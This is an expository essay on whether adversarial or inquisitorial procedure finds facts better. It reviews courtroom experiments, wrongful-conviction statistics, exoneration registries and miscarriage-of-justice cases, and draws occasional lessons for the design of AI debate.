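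The two theories also describe different kinds of reasoning. In the prime-counting debate, every step follows strictly from the one before, so one false step refutes the whole claim. A verdict on the bridge would rest on many pieces of evidence (a thin hanger, a clogged drain, an engineer's worried email), none of which settles the matter alone, so showing that one is weak doesn't refute the case. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters could state their confidence in each point and lose only for overconfidence, but they note that people often find such arguments hard to judge and that only experiments can show whether the idea works.

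## Which procedure finds facts better in the laboratory?

Psychologists began testing the two procedures in the early 1970s. At the University of North Carolina, the psychologist John Thibaut, the law professor Laurens Walker and a graduate student, Allan Lind, had students argue or decide simplified cases, several of them about much the same tavern fight. In one version, Zemp knocks his old friend Adams to the floor and throws something at him, and Adams stabs Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only issue is whether Adams used more force than self-defence allows.

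### One presenter or two

Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972), in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making*, tested Fuller's claim that opposing advocates keep a factfinder from judging too soon. They wrote fifty short statements of fact about a fight, half suggesting that the defendant had acted lawfully and half that he had not, and asked panels of college students to decide the case. Beforehand, they gave half the students a reason to expect guilt by reading them cases in which the same kind of conduct had usually turned out to be unlawful.

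In the adversarial version, one student at a table marked "prosecution" read out the twenty-five damaging statements, and another at a table marked "defense" read out the twenty-five favourable ones. In the version that stood for inquisitorial procedure, one person read out all fifty, still sorted into the same two groups.

The number of presenters made no statistically significant difference to how students voted if they had not been led to expect a particular verdict. Students who had been led to expect guilt voted guilty more often when one person presented all the evidence. This difference was largest partway through, when they had heard only the incriminating half.

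In their 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book about the experiments, Diamond and Zeisel suggest that listeners expect a prosecutor to give a slanted account and so discount it, while they trust a neutral presenter more. If so, the experiment supports Fuller's conclusion but not his reason for it. His reason concerned judges who lead the questioning, and nobody asked questions in this experiment.

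The side that spoke last also had more influence. This is awkward for the theory of debate, because Kovařík and Carey's model predicts that speaking order makes no difference when the evidence is roughly of this kind, fifty separate reasons for and against guilt. The model assumes a judge who adds up the reasons correctly, which these students apparently did not do.

### Damaska's objections

Damaska accepted these results but denied that they showed which procedure is better at finding facts. The students never had to work out what happened. In a real trial, a waitress might testify that Zemp was reaching for a chair, and the court would have to decide whether she had seen it properly and was telling the truth. The experimenters presented their fifty statements as settled facts, so the students mainly had to evaluate whether the law excused the stabbing. Damaska thought this was more like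 hearing closing arguments than hearing evidence, and he added that a judge can reject even the facts behind a closing argument.

The case also had no correct answer to check the students' judgments against, so those who followed their expectation of guilt may have been right. Thibaut and colleagues referred to a widespread belief that a biased factfinder makes more mistakes, but their experiment could not test it.

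Damaska's most basic complaint was that the simulation left out the active judge, who is the essence of inquisitorial procedure. In both the adversarial and inquisitorial versions, the students only listened, and they received the facts already sorted into those for and against the defendant. Advocates present a case this way, but a witness telling a story to a German judge does not. Thibaut and colleagues knew their inquisitorial version was impure but believed it captured much of the real procedure.

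The case was also evenly balanced, with twenty-five statements on each side. Damaska compared it to the puzzle of the donkey that stands between two equal haystacks until something nudges it. An implanted expectation might have a large effect in such a case but hardly any in a lopsided one. He also suspected that the difference between one presenter and two might disappear if the students had to find guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

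Damaska thought the experiment did support a narrower claim, that in close cases a two-sided summing-up of established facts counteracts an expectation of guilt better than a one-sided summing-up does. This is little help in choosing between an American and a German court. It may be more useful to AI developers, since the judge in an AI debate also mostly reads material that others have selected and sorted, and a single system that presents both sides is one alternative to two labelled partisans. But the experiment did not measure which arrangement leads to more correct answers, which is what developers would want to know.

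Diamond and Zeisel objected that the two procedures differed more in the laboratory than they do in real courts, since European lawyers also propose evidence and question witnesses. Some of the later studies in the series did exaggerate the difference, by using a judge who learned about the case only by questioning the parties and who decided alone when to stop. The 1972 experiment, however, understated it.

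### Buying facts

*Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973) shifted the focus from the judge to the lawyers. Damaska thought that who collects the evidence matters much more than who asks the questions in court. If he was right, the lawyers were a more promising subject.

In this experiment, 104 first-year law students acted as lawyers in the case of Adams and Zemp. Each could buy facts from the experimenter up to five times, using points they believed would count towards their pay. Each extra fact cost more than the last, as tends to happen in a real investigation. They then chose which of their facts to pass on to the judge.

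Half of the students were partisans. The experimenters told them to advance one party's interests and said that their pay depended partly on the verdict. The other half were neutral. They were told to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible", and their pay did not depend on the result. Each student also heard whether the lawyer on the other side was partisan or neutral. The experimenters arranged for 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the facts each student bought to favour that student's side.

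Partisans bought clearly more facts than neutral students only when three quarters of the facts were against them, averaging about 26 facts compared with about 20 for neutral students. When half or three quarters of the facts favoured them, they bought about as many as the neutral students did, with no statistically significant difference.

The extra effort by partisans with bad facts partly supports Dewatripont and Tirole's argument that investigators need a stake in the outcome. But their model also implies that somebody with no stake has little reason to search, and the neutral students bought plenty of facts even though they lost points for each purchase. Perhaps students will work conscientiously without a financial incentive for the length of an experiment, but an official with two hundred open files may not.

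The partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their side. Lind and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0 (the student passed on facts in the proportions in which they were found) to 1 (the student distorted those proportions as far as possible). Across conditions, partisans averaged between 0.81 and 0.97, and neutral students between 0.01 and 0.15.

To see what would reach the judge, Lind and colleagues then matched students into pairs. Counting each fact once, even if both lawyers presented it, the judge received between 18 and 20 facts whichever kind of lawyers the pair contained. So the experiment gives no support to the common claim that partisan lawyers bring more of the relevant facts to light. (There were only five to ten pairs in each condition, so it could easily have missed a small difference.) The kinds of pair did differ in the balance of the facts they delivered:

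| Lawyers in the pair | Balance of facts found | Balance reaching the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two neutral | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| Two partisan | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two partisan | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
| One partisan, one neutral (partisan's share first) | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One partisan, one neutral (partisan's share first) | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
| One partisan, one neutral (partisan's share first) | 75–25 | 88–12 |

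The mixed pairs resemble a German criminal court, where the defence lawyer is partisan and the prosecutor is supposed to be less partisan than in America. The mixed pairs' presentations always favoured the partisan's side. Lind and colleagues remark that this would suit a society that wants to give the accused a constant advantage.

When both lawyers were partisan, the evidence the judge heard was skewed towards the side with the weaker case. In these pairs, the student with the weak case bought 27.5 facts on average, and the student with the strong case bought 17. A quarter of the first student's facts, about 7, helped the weak side, and three quarters of the second student's, about 13, helped the strong side. Since each student held back almost everything harmful, the judge should have received those facts in a ratio of about 35 to 65, which accounts for nearly all of the skew.

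### When the shift helps and when it misleads

Whether the judge is better off with 36–64 than with 25–75 depends on how well the facts the lawyers found represent all the facts. Suppose a complete investigation of the bridge collapse would turn up equally strong evidence for the town and for the firm, but the firm keeps tidy records and the town does not, so three quarters of what the lawyers find at first favours the firm. Lind and colleagues call this kind of chance imbalance a sampling error. Two neutral investigators would report the 25–75 balance they found, and nothing in the procedure would correct it. Two partisans would report something like 36–64, which is still wrong but closer to the true balance of 50–50.

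Now suppose that a complete investigation would also have produced a 25–75 split, because the firm designed the bridge properly. Then the neutral investigators have given the judge an accurate account, and the partisans have made a strong case look weaker than it is. Lind and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote. On these figures, the partisans' version is more accurate than the neutral investigators' only if the weak side's real share of the evidence is above about 30 per cent.

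The benefit is less impressive than it first appears, because the experimenters had fixed the proportions of helpful and unhelpful facts. A student with a weak case who kept buying facts went on getting one helpful fact in four, however long the search lasted. If a real case looked lopsided only because of sampling error, further searching should start to turn up the missing evidence, and a neutral investigator who kept going would find it too. The experiment showed that partisans made a lopsided case look more balanced, but not that they did so only when the full evidence was more balanced.

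In a criminal trial, such a pull towards an even split would probably prevent more convictions than it caused. When the evidence runs three to one against the accused, the pull makes proof beyond reasonable doubt harder, but when it favours the accused by the same ratio, the pull usually doesn't help the prosecution nearly enough to convict. This may be why Lind and colleagues thought partisan lawyers best suited a policy of demanding overwhelming proof. A civil judge who went by the balance of the evidence would reach the same verdict at 36–64 as at 25–75, though the case would look closer than it was.

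Diamond and Zeisel doubted that practising lawyers would behave like these students. Each student had one case and could succeed only by working harder on it. A public defender with too many clients might respond to bad early facts by seeking a plea bargain and spending the time on a case with better prospects. If so, the extra searching that produced the whole effect would disappear, or might even shift to the side already ahead. Diamond and Zeisel noted that an experiment could easily test this by giving each student several cases.

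Partisans passed on slightly more facts that harmed their own side when the opponent was also a partisan, which surprised the experimenters. Lind and colleagues suspected that open opposition made the students so keen to win that they misread some harmful facts as helpful. Students who overestimated how many of the facts favoured them did tend to pass on a smaller proportion of favourable ones (the correlation was −0.60). Diamond and Zeisel preferred a tactical explanation. Defence lawyers often ask their own client about a criminal record, because it does less damage that way than if the prosecutor brings it out.

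*The Adversarial Bias* (2025), an article in the *Annual Review of Law and Social Science*, gives the misreading explanation some support. It suggests that playing an adversarial role shifts people's own interpretation of the evidence towards the side they represent. If that is right, a court cannot rely on the assumption in most of the economists' models that an advocate privately knows how strong the case is and is merely hiding it.

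### Witnesses and a filmed fight

Damaska proposed an experiment in which the researchers would know the true facts. They would film a staged crime, such as a drunken driver killing someone, and watch it repeatedly to list every fact a viewer could observe. Other people would watch the film and serve as witnesses, perhaps with one liar planted among them. Lawyers would prepare and question the witnesses in the adversarial trials, and the judge would question them in the inquisitorial ones. Some judges would start out expecting guilt and others would not. All the judges would list their factual findings, which the researchers would check against the film.

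Suitable people would be hard to find, because American judges have little practice leading interrogations and continental lawyers have little practice cross-examining. Damaska still thought the design could work. He expected believers in the continental style to predict that it would do better even with a biased judge, and believers in cross-examination to predict the reverse.

Sheppard and Vidmar (1980), in *Adversary Pretrial Procedures and Testimonial Evidence*, did something like the first half of this plan. In two studies, of 52 and 51 psychology undergraduates, participants watched a film of a fight. Each then had an interview with a different student, who played either a partisan or a neutral lawyer. A week after seeing the film, the witnesses testified about the fight.

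In both studies, witnesses interviewed by a partisan lawyer tended to slant their testimony towards that lawyer's client. The slant also influenced listeners who didn't know about the interviews, affecting both their impressions of the facts and their judgements of who was responsible. Damaska had described this danger in the coaching of witnesses. It is damaging evidence against partisan preparation because the testimony is distorted before the judge hears it.

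The effect depended heavily on the lawyer. Sheppard and Vidmar measured the students' Machiavellianism, roughly a readiness to manipulate people, and partisans who scored low on it frequently ended up with testimony unfavourable to their clients. This suggests that the slants of two opposing lawyers in a real trial would cancel out only if the two were about equally manipulative. Sheppard and Vidmar thought that trained lawyers would probably influence witnesses more than their students did, but allowed that real procedures might contain safeguards that their simulation lacked.

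Murray's *A Comparative Law Experiment* describes a class the author taught at Harvard Law School in the spring of 1997. The students held full trials of the same simulated car accident under American and German civil procedure, applying American law to the dispute both times. A driver insisted that she had stopped at a stop sign, but a neighbour who was on her porch said the driver had not. The American-style lawyers started with a complete file of witness statements and medical reports, while the German-style lawyers had only their own client's material and public records such as the police report.

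This captured far more of the two procedures than fifty statements read aloud could. But the same students served as witnesses and factfinders in both trials, so they already knew the case by their second trial, and there was no film to show whether the driver had stopped. Murray warns that a single simple case cannot show an advantage for either system.

### Facts that stay hidden

In 2000, Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues published an experiment comparing how well the two procedures reveal a fact that one party wants to hide. The inquisitorial procedure revealed more when information was private, meaning that one party knew the damaging fact and the other had no hint of it. The adversarial procedure did better when information was correlated, so that what one party knew gave a clue to what the other was hiding.

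In the bridge case, the town's lawyer can press the firm hard about a suppressed strength test if the town has seen the laboratory's invoice, but otherwise may never think to ask. Two AI debaters that have read the same documents are in the position of the lawyer whose client has seen the invoice, at least for what those documents contain.

Block and Parker (2004), in *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding*, studied how people decide when the decisive fact does not come out. They tested a prediction from Shin's model, in which the arbitrator treats silence as evidence against the party more likely to have found something helpful. Their participants did not reason this way. Those in the adversarial version were more likely to divide the money equally than those in the inquisitorial version.

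Splitting the money could cancel the advantage of hearing the parties. In the earlier example of the old test report, drawing the right inference from silence cut the error rate to 5 per cent. Neither side produces the report in 40 per cent of cases. An arbitrator who splits the money in all of those cases sends half of it to the wrong party, or 20 per cent of all the money at stake, which is no better than having the arbitrator search alone. Real people may split the money only some of the time, and would then lose only part of the benefit.

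### Seeming fair and being right

According to Crombag's *Adversarial or Inquisitorial* (2003), Thibaut and Walker concluded from their experiments that adversarial procedure was better both at establishing the facts and at combating bias, and that people preferred it whatever system they had grown up with. The claim about facts goes well beyond the experiments, since the 1972 study had no correct answer to find and the 1973 study found no gain in the number of facts delivered. The claim about preferences has better support, but it concerns how fair people think a procedure is, not how often its findings are true.

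Diamond and Zeisel describe one preference study in which students stood trial for business espionage in a simulated case. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and told the rest nothing. Both the accused and the people watching rated the adversarial version more favourably. In another study, students in the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred adversarial presentation when they could choose among several procedures. Diamond and Zeisel were impressed that this included the French and German students, who were not used to adversarial procedure, but they wondered whether less educated adults would be as reluctant to hand control to a judge.

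A further study examined what made adversarial procedure appealing. The accused were more satisfied when there were two lawyers instead of one, when their lawyer was on their side, and when they had chosen the lawyer themselves. Each of these raised satisfaction by about the same amount. Observers cared only whether there were two lawyers. A trial can have all of these features and still reach the wrong verdict, and choosing one's own lawyer may make a trial easier to accept even if that lawyer misleads the court. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews the large literature that grew out of this work and reports that people care enormously about how others reach decisions about them.

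In Sevier's *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff* (2014), participants thought that adversarial procedure produced less truth but more justice than inquisitorial procedure. In a second study, litigants' ratings of the adversarial system for both truth and justice depended strongly on the outcome of the dispute, while their ratings of the inquisitorial system did not. So even beliefs about accuracy may partly reflect who won. Both studies measured opinions, and people could be mistaken about which procedure finds more of the truth.

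Thibaut and Walker later came to a more qualified view. In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), they distinguished cognitive conflicts, where the aim is to establish what is true, from conflicts of interest, where the aim is to divide something justly between the parties. They recommended inquisitorial procedure for purely scientific disputes and adversarial procedure for all legal cases.

They were writing during an argument over "science courts", proposed bodies that would settle the factual side of policy disputes without political interference. According to Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, supporters disagreed about whether such a body should work like an administrative hearing or a trial. President Ford's administration backed the idea, but critics at a public hearing in 1976 doubted that anyone could separate scientific facts from moral and political questions. They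 also feared that cross-examination would add expense and get in the way of finding the facts. The plan faded after that year's election.

The weak point in Thibaut and Walker's advice is the claim that every legal case is mainly a conflict of interest. Who stabbed Zemp is as much a question of truth as how fast steel corrodes. Participants in Sevier's 2020 experiments saw a whodunit murder case as far more about truth than justice, and cases that depend on whether someone behaved reasonably as more about justice. They also saw the liability stage of a trial as mainly about truth and the punishment stage as mainly about justice. They were readier to accept a tribunal and its decision when its procedure matched the purpose of the dispute, for instance when an inquisitorial tribunal settled a question of fact, though this too was a measure of acceptance rather than accuracy.

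Under Thibaut and Walker's 1978 scheme, many questions that researchers hope to settle by AI debate, such as whether a mathematical proof contains a mistake, would count as cognitive conflicts and go to an inquisitor. But AI debate is meant for questions that the judge cannot investigate unaided, so following the scheme would mean having another AI system investigate and trusting it to be neutral.

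## How often are innocent people convicted, and why does defence counsel not prevent it?

Damaska wanted to film a staged crime because the film would show whether a court had reached the right answer. Real trials almost never have such a record, so researchers have to estimate indirectly how often courts convict innocent people.

### Estimates made without knowing the truth

American lawyers and courts examine death sentences more closely than any other punishment, so false convictions are more likely to come to light in these cases. Courts often reduce the sentence to life imprisonment, and much of this scrutiny then stops. In 2014, the law professor Samuel Gross and three colleagues published an estimate of the false conviction rate that allows for this. They studied 7,482 people sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004, of whom 117, or 1.6 per cent, had been exonerated. Many of the others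 had left death row before anyone finished checking their cases.

Gross and his colleagues used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. As an invented example, suppose courts sentence 1,000 people to death, and 20 of them win exoneration in the first ten years. Judges then reduce the sentences of half the remaining 980 to life imprisonment, and the lawyers turn to more urgent cases. Over the next ten years, 10 of the 490 still facing execution win exoneration. The raw count is 30 in 1,000, or 3 per cent. Survival analysis instead multiplies the proportions who get through each period without exoneration:

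(980/1,000) × (480/490) = 0.96

So about 4 per cent would have won exoneration if everybody had stayed under threat of execution for the full twenty years.

For the real data, the estimate was 4.1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.2. The method assumes that prisoners who leave death row are as likely to be innocent as those who stay. Gross and his colleagues thought those who leave were probably more likely to be innocent, since doubt about guilt is one reason for reducing a sentence. If so, 4.1 per cent is too low. The estimate also leaves out people whose innocence nobody would ever have discovered.

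*Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions* (Toglia, Helm and colleagues, 2026) puts the rate of wrongful conviction in capital cases at about 1 to 5 per cent. It also reports that a few well-designed studies found a rate of about 11 per cent in special settings, such as cases with DNA evidence. Death sentences are a tiny share of American convictions, and the rate for other crimes, such as burglary, could be higher or lower.

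Another approach is to compare the jury's verdict with the judge's opinion of the same case. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel collected judges' reports on 3,576 criminal jury trials, including how each judge would have decided the case. Judge and jury agreed in about 78 per cent of trials. In about 19 per cent the judge would have convicted someone the jury acquitted, and in about 3 per cent the judge would have acquitted someone the jury convicted.

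In 2007, the statistician Bruce Spencer showed how to estimate the accuracy of juries from how often they agree with judges, without assuming that the judge is always right. In the simplest version, judge and jury are each right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If *a* is 0.87, they agree about 77 per cent of the time, close to the rate Kalven and Zeisel found. Spencer analysed a newer set of American trials and concluded that the jury was right in at most 87 per cent of them. Under stronger assumptions, he estimated that about 10 per cent of the convictions were wrong, with a standard error of 3 percentage points.

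The 87 per cent is a maximum because the errors of judge and jury are usually related. They hear the same witnesses, so if a witness lies convincingly, both reach the wrong verdict, and their agreement makes them look more accurate than they are. Comparing their verdicts is therefore much better at exposing misjudgements of the evidence than at exposing false evidence, which most known wrongful convictions involve.

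### Counting exonerations

The US National Registry of Exonerations lists people who were convicted and later cleared by a court, prosecutor or governor after new evidence of innocence emerged. It contains about 3,800 cases since 1989. The registry had counted 97 exonerations for 2025 by 6 April 2026, according to its annual report, which Levy (2026) quotes in *April 14*, a post on his blog about forensic error. This is the lowest figure in any of the registry's annual reports since 2013, but it will rise as more cases come to light. The figure for 2024 has already risen from 147 to 158.

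The European Registry of Exonerations, founded in 2024, is much smaller. *European exonerations* (Schneider, Geven and Schell-Leugers, 2026) describes the 144 cases from 20 countries that the registry held in May 2026. Germany has 33, Italy 18 and the Netherlands 15. The United Kingdom has its own registry, with 507 cases, 420 of them from England and Wales.

The registries also record what contributed to each conviction. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many cases have several causes.

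| Contributing factor | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| False accusation or perjury | 65% | 33% |
| Official misconduct | 62% | 17% |
| False or misleading forensic evidence | 29% | 25% |
| Inadequate defence | 28% | not recorded |
| Mistaken or flawed eyewitness identification | 27% | 24% |
| False confession | 13% | 35% |

The figures for forensic evidence and eyewitnesses are very similar, but the other differences are hard to interpret. Schneider and colleagues point out that the European registry's founders all specialise in false confessions, so they may have heard about more of those cases. Schneider and colleagues also think the registry almost certainly undercounts official misconduct, which seldom appears in public sources. The registry records no misconduct in the 15 Dutch cases, yet Toglia and colleagues describe the interrogations in the best-known Dutch wrongful conviction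 as coercive.

### Why the counts cannot rank the two procedures

The United States has about 11 recorded exonerations per million people, England and Wales about 7, and Germany about 0.4. These figures are useless for judging whether adversarial courts convict more innocent people.

Americans look much harder for wrongful convictions. According to Toglia and colleagues, a network of more than 60 independent innocence organisations has contributed to about 850 exonerations. About 110 prosecutors' offices have conviction integrity units, which reinvestigate old cases and have produced more than 600 exonerations in the past decade. In England and Wales, the Criminal Cases Review Commission, a public body, can send convictions back to the appeal courts, and 260 of the convictions in the UK registry were overturned that way. A formal review body played a part in only 12 of the 144 European cases.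 The European registry's researchers also have to find their cases in newspapers, podcasts and published judgments, because most court files are closed to them.

A single scandal can greatly increase the totals. In 2022, courts in Cook County, Illinois, cleared 99 people of drug crimes after the discovery that a Chicago police sergeant, Ronald Watts, and his officers had planted drugs and weapons on suspects. The Post Office's prosecutions of its branch managers, which relied on faulty accounting software, accounted for 97 of the cases from England and Wales.

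The rules for correcting errors also differ. In the Netherlands, either side can appeal to three new judges, who hear the whole case again. After that, the case can reopen only if there is new evidence, and it rarely does. American appeal courts mostly review whether the trial followed the rules. Of the first 200 Americans exonerated by DNA, only 28 won any relief on appeal. A Dutch court might correct a mistake within two years that an American innocence project would need twenty years to expose. Only the American correction would appear in a registry. The European registry excludes convictions overturned on ordinary appeal, so it leaves out Amanda Knox, who spent almost four years in an Italian prison.

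Guilty pleas further complicate the comparison. They resolve more than 90 per cent of American criminal cases and 70 to 80 per cent of those in England and Wales, while the Netherlands has no established system of guilty pleas. An American exoneration after a guilty plea doesn't show how well American trials find facts. The cases also differ in seriousness. Murder accounts for 37 per cent of American exonerations, while murder, attempted murder and manslaughter together account for 56 per cent of European ones, partly because newspapers cover killings.

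A court can convict fewer innocent people simply by demanding more proof, so even a perfect count of innocent people in prison would not be enough to rank the procedures. For example, an English jury can convict by ten votes to two, while an American jury must be unanimous. The UK registry includes at least 46 convictions by majority verdict.

The share of convictions that are wrongful also depends on how many innocent people the police send to court. Suppose two courts each convict 90 per cent of guilty defendants and 10 per cent of innocent ones. If 5 of every 100 defendants in the first court are innocent, about 0.6 per cent of its convictions will be wrong. If 20 of every 100 in the second are innocent, 2.7 per cent will be. The difference is due entirely to the police, but somebody comparing the courts' prisoners would think the second court was much less accurate.

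### Outreau and Schiedam

Inquisitorial procedure has also produced notorious failures. In 2001, a young French investigating judge, Fabrice Burgaud, took charge of a case of child sexual abuse in Outreau, a town near Boulogne. One of the abusers, Myriam Badaoui, accused many other people, including a priest, a bailiff and a taxi driver, and some of the children also named them. Thirteen of the people who stood trial were innocent. Several had spent years in prison awaiting trial, and another suspect had died there. The first court acquitted seven of them in 2004 and convicted six. An appeal court in Paris acquitted those six in December 2005, after Badaoui admitted in court that she had lied about them.

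A parliamentary inquiry reported in 2006 that Burgaud had concentrated on evidence of guilt, despite his duty to look for evidence on both sides, and had failed to test the accusations properly. For example, he had brought suspects face to face with several accusers at once, which made it easier for the accusers to support one another's stories. The judges who reviewed his work repeatedly approved the detentions. The inquiry also criticised the expert assessments of the children and the press coverage, and recommended that investigating judges work in panels. Parliament passed a law requiring this in 2007, postponed it several times and abandoned it in 2016. None of the thirteen meets the European registry's definition of an exoneree, because no conviction had become final.

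The Dutch case began in 2000, when a man attacked two children in a park in Schiedam and killed one of them, a ten-year-old girl. Toglia and colleagues recount that police coerced an innocent man into confessing. Every court that heard the case convicted him. He spent four years in prison before the real killer confessed and his DNA was found to match DNA from the scene. An official evaluation in 2005 blamed police and prosecutors for settling on their suspect too early and explaining away evidence that did not fit. It also criticised how the forensic findings were presented to the courts, which had not heard the full extent of the scientists' doubts.

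These cases resemble what Fuller warned about, except that the early theory formed during the investigation and reached the trial judges in the file. The defence teams could object, but they had little control over what went into the file. Dutch judges rely on the file so heavily that they rarely question witnesses at the hearing. At Outreau, the false accusations collapsed when the accuser had to answer questions in open court.

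In response to miscarriages of justice, Dutch police now use a "devil's advocate" to challenge the main theory in serious investigations. England responded to its own miscarriages of justice by instead creating the Criminal Cases Review Commission, an official investigator that works for neither side.

### Forensic testimony that nobody challenged

The accused in an American trial has a lawyer to challenge the prosecution, so it is puzzling that so much bad evidence survives. At Gary Dotson's trial for rape in 1979, for example, the prosecution's analyst told the jury that the semen came from a man with type B blood, that Dotson had type B blood, and that only 11 per cent of white men did. The analyst did not mention that the accuser was also type B. Her fluids were mixed into the sample and could have accounted for everything the test detected, so the semen could have come from any man.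 A defence lawyer who asked for her blood type and understood the answer could have shown that the evidence was worthless. Dotson's accuser later admitted she had invented the rape, and in 1989 he became the first innocent American exonerated by DNA testing after conviction.

Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, looked for the same kind of error in other trials of people whom DNA later cleared. They identified 156 such people whose trials had included forensic testimony for the prosecution, and obtained transcripts for 137. In 82 of those 137 trials (60 per cent), a prosecution analyst drew conclusions that the data contradicted or did not support. The invalid testimony came from 72 analysts at 52 laboratories, practices and hospitals in 25 states. Blood-group evidence like that in the Dotson case was invalid in 57 of the 100 trials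 that included it, and microscopic hair comparison in 25 of 65. One analyst said that a certain reddish-yellow shade of hair occurred in about 5 per cent of people, although nobody had collected data on how common different kinds of hair are.

Defence lawyers rarely cross-examined analysts about their invalid claims and often ignored the science in their closing speeches. Defence experts appeared in only 19 of the trials. Courts often refuse to pay for them, and without one a lawyer may not realise that an analyst's claim is invalid. This is a serious problem for the economists' models, in which the opponent recognises a slanted claim and has a better one ready.

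In other trials, the defence noticed the error, but it made no difference. At Gerald Davis's trial, the prosecution's analyst, Fred Zain, attributed a mismatch between Davis and the semen to bacterial contamination. A defence expert, paid $100, testified that the semen could not have come from Davis. The jury convicted him, and the appeal court found no injustice. At Drew Whitley's trial, an analyst said she could not tell whether some short hairs were his. The prosecutor then told the jury that the analyst had no doubt they were. Whitley's lawyer immediately objected and asked for a mistrial. The judge remembered the analyst's answer much as the lawyer did, but said he was not certain and left the jurors to rely on their own memories.

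The Whitley case is particularly awkward for the theory of AI debate. The dispute had narrowed to a single statement that anyone could have checked against the court's own record, which is what debate is meant to achieve, but nobody settled it for the jury. Finding the decisive point helps little if the judge does not then check it.

Garrett and Neufeld acknowledge limits to their findings. Most of the trials were for rape and took place in the 1980s. Nearly all included other evidence of guilt, so the invalid testimony may not have caused the convictions. Neufeld also co-founded the Innocence Project, which had helped free many of these defendants. A larger limitation is that every trial in the sample ended with the conviction of an innocent person, which excludes cases where cross-examination exposed a bad analyst and the jury acquitted. Researchers can learn from the transcripts how cross-examination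 fails, but can't use them to estimate how often it succeeds.

### Evidence that the defence never saw

Defence lawyers cannot use evidence they do not know exists. Since *Brady v. Maryland* in 1963, American prosecutors have had a constitutional duty to give the defence any important evidence that favours the accused, but they often fail to do so. Levy (2026), in *April 29; National Registry*, quotes the US registry's finding that 70 of the 97 exonerations in 2025 involved official misconduct. Officials did not disclose evidence favourable to the defence in 55 cases, tampered with witnesses in 42, and lied under oath in 30. In England and Wales, 35 per cent of the recorded cases involved inadequate disclosure, or 18 per cent excluding the Post Office cases.

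Toglia and colleagues describe the case of a man named Dennis, whom three eyewitnesses had identified as a murderer. He said that he had been on a bus at the time and had seen a woman he knew. She remembered seeing him, but thought it was later in the day, which ruined his alibi. The prosecution had a receipt showing that his timing was right, but did not give it to the defence. The woman was honestly mistaken, and without the receipt Dennis's lawyer had no evidence to correct her with, however skilfully he cross-examined her. A federal appeals court ruled in Dennis's favour in 2016.

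Even Milgrom and Roberts's shrewd judge could have inferred nothing from the prosecution's silence without knowing that the receipt existed. The Dennis case also fits Block and Parker's finding that adversarial procedure reveals less when only one side has any hint of the damaging fact. This is common in American criminal cases because the police do most of the investigating and pass what they find to the prosecution.

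Some prosecutors hide evidence deliberately, but others may not recognise that what they have would help the defence. In *The Adversarial Bias*, the legal scholar Dan Simon describes a bias that affects partisans' motives and emotions as well as their reading of the evidence. The duty to disclose depends on prosecutors noticing that something helps the other side, and a prosecutor who has spent months building a case against Dennis could sincerely believe the receipt was meaningless. Simon's argument suggests that harsher punishment for concealment would do little to prevent this kind of failure. It would help more to have somebody outside the prosecution team read the file, or to let the defence read all of it.

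The same bias should affect defence lawyers, but it does less harm in this respect because they have no general duty to produce evidence of guilt. It might still harm a client, since a lawyer who has come to believe in a weak alibi may advise the client to reject a good plea offer or fail to prepare for the obvious attack on the alibi.

### Liars, honest mistakes and forced confessions

Lying accusers first led English judges to let defence lawyers question witnesses, and they remain a serious problem. False accusation or perjury is the most common factor in American exonerations, although the category also includes honest errors, so it is a poor guide to how many liars get past cross-examination. Sherman Townsend's conviction for a burglary in Minneapolis in 1998 depended on a man from the neighbourhood, who told police he was certain he had seen Townsend running from the house. The man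 was the burglar, and had named Townsend to divert suspicion from himself. He admitted this when the two later met in prison. The National Registry of Exonerations also lists inadequate defence as a cause of Townsend's conviction, so a better lawyer might have caught the lie.

Cross-examination is probably weaker against honest mistakes than against lies. A skilled lawyer can catch a liar in a contradiction, but an eyewitness who has sincerely picked out the wrong man believes his own testimony, and has often grown more certain of it by the time of the trial. In the Dennis case, several of the appeal judges still thought that three eyewitnesses made strong evidence. Edwin Borchard, who collected 65 American wrongful convictions nearly a century ago, found mistaken identification in 45 per cent of them. The most promising remedies come long before a trial. A task force prompted by the Dennis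 case recommended recording how confident witnesses are when they first identify somebody, before anyone can encourage them.

False confessions are more common in the gravest cases. The Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States* lists 137 people exonerated of murder by DNA, and in 83 of their cases (61 per cent) the accused, a co-defendant or both had falsely confessed. According to the research summarised by Schneider and colleagues, long and repeated interrogations wear suspects down, and interrogators may play down the consequences of confessing or exaggerate those of denial, until an innocent person confesses to make the questioning stop. Young people and people with intellectual disabilities or mental illness are especially vulnerable. By the time a defence lawyer can act, the client has to explain why he confessed falsely.

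A bad investigation can also produce several pieces of false evidence that seem to support each other. Levy includes the registry's account of Gregorio Cardona and five other men, whom Illinois courts convicted in connection with a killing in 1987. The Chicago detective Reynaldo Guevara and his colleagues beat false confessions out of suspects and pressed witnesses into false identifications, and their misconduct contributed to more than 50 wrongful convictions. Suppose a jury thinks a confession and an identification are each ten times as likely if the accused is guilty as if he is innocent. If the two are independent, together they favour guilt by a hundred to one. If one detective forced both, the second adds nothing to the first. A defence lawyer who attacks them one at a time will still leave the jury wondering how two separate pieces of evidence could both be wrong.

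About 80 per cent of the American exonerations have more than one contributing factor, so combinations of factors may be a common problem. Toglia and colleagues note that laboratory experiments miss these combinations because they usually study one factor at a time.

### Weak lawyers and guilty pleas

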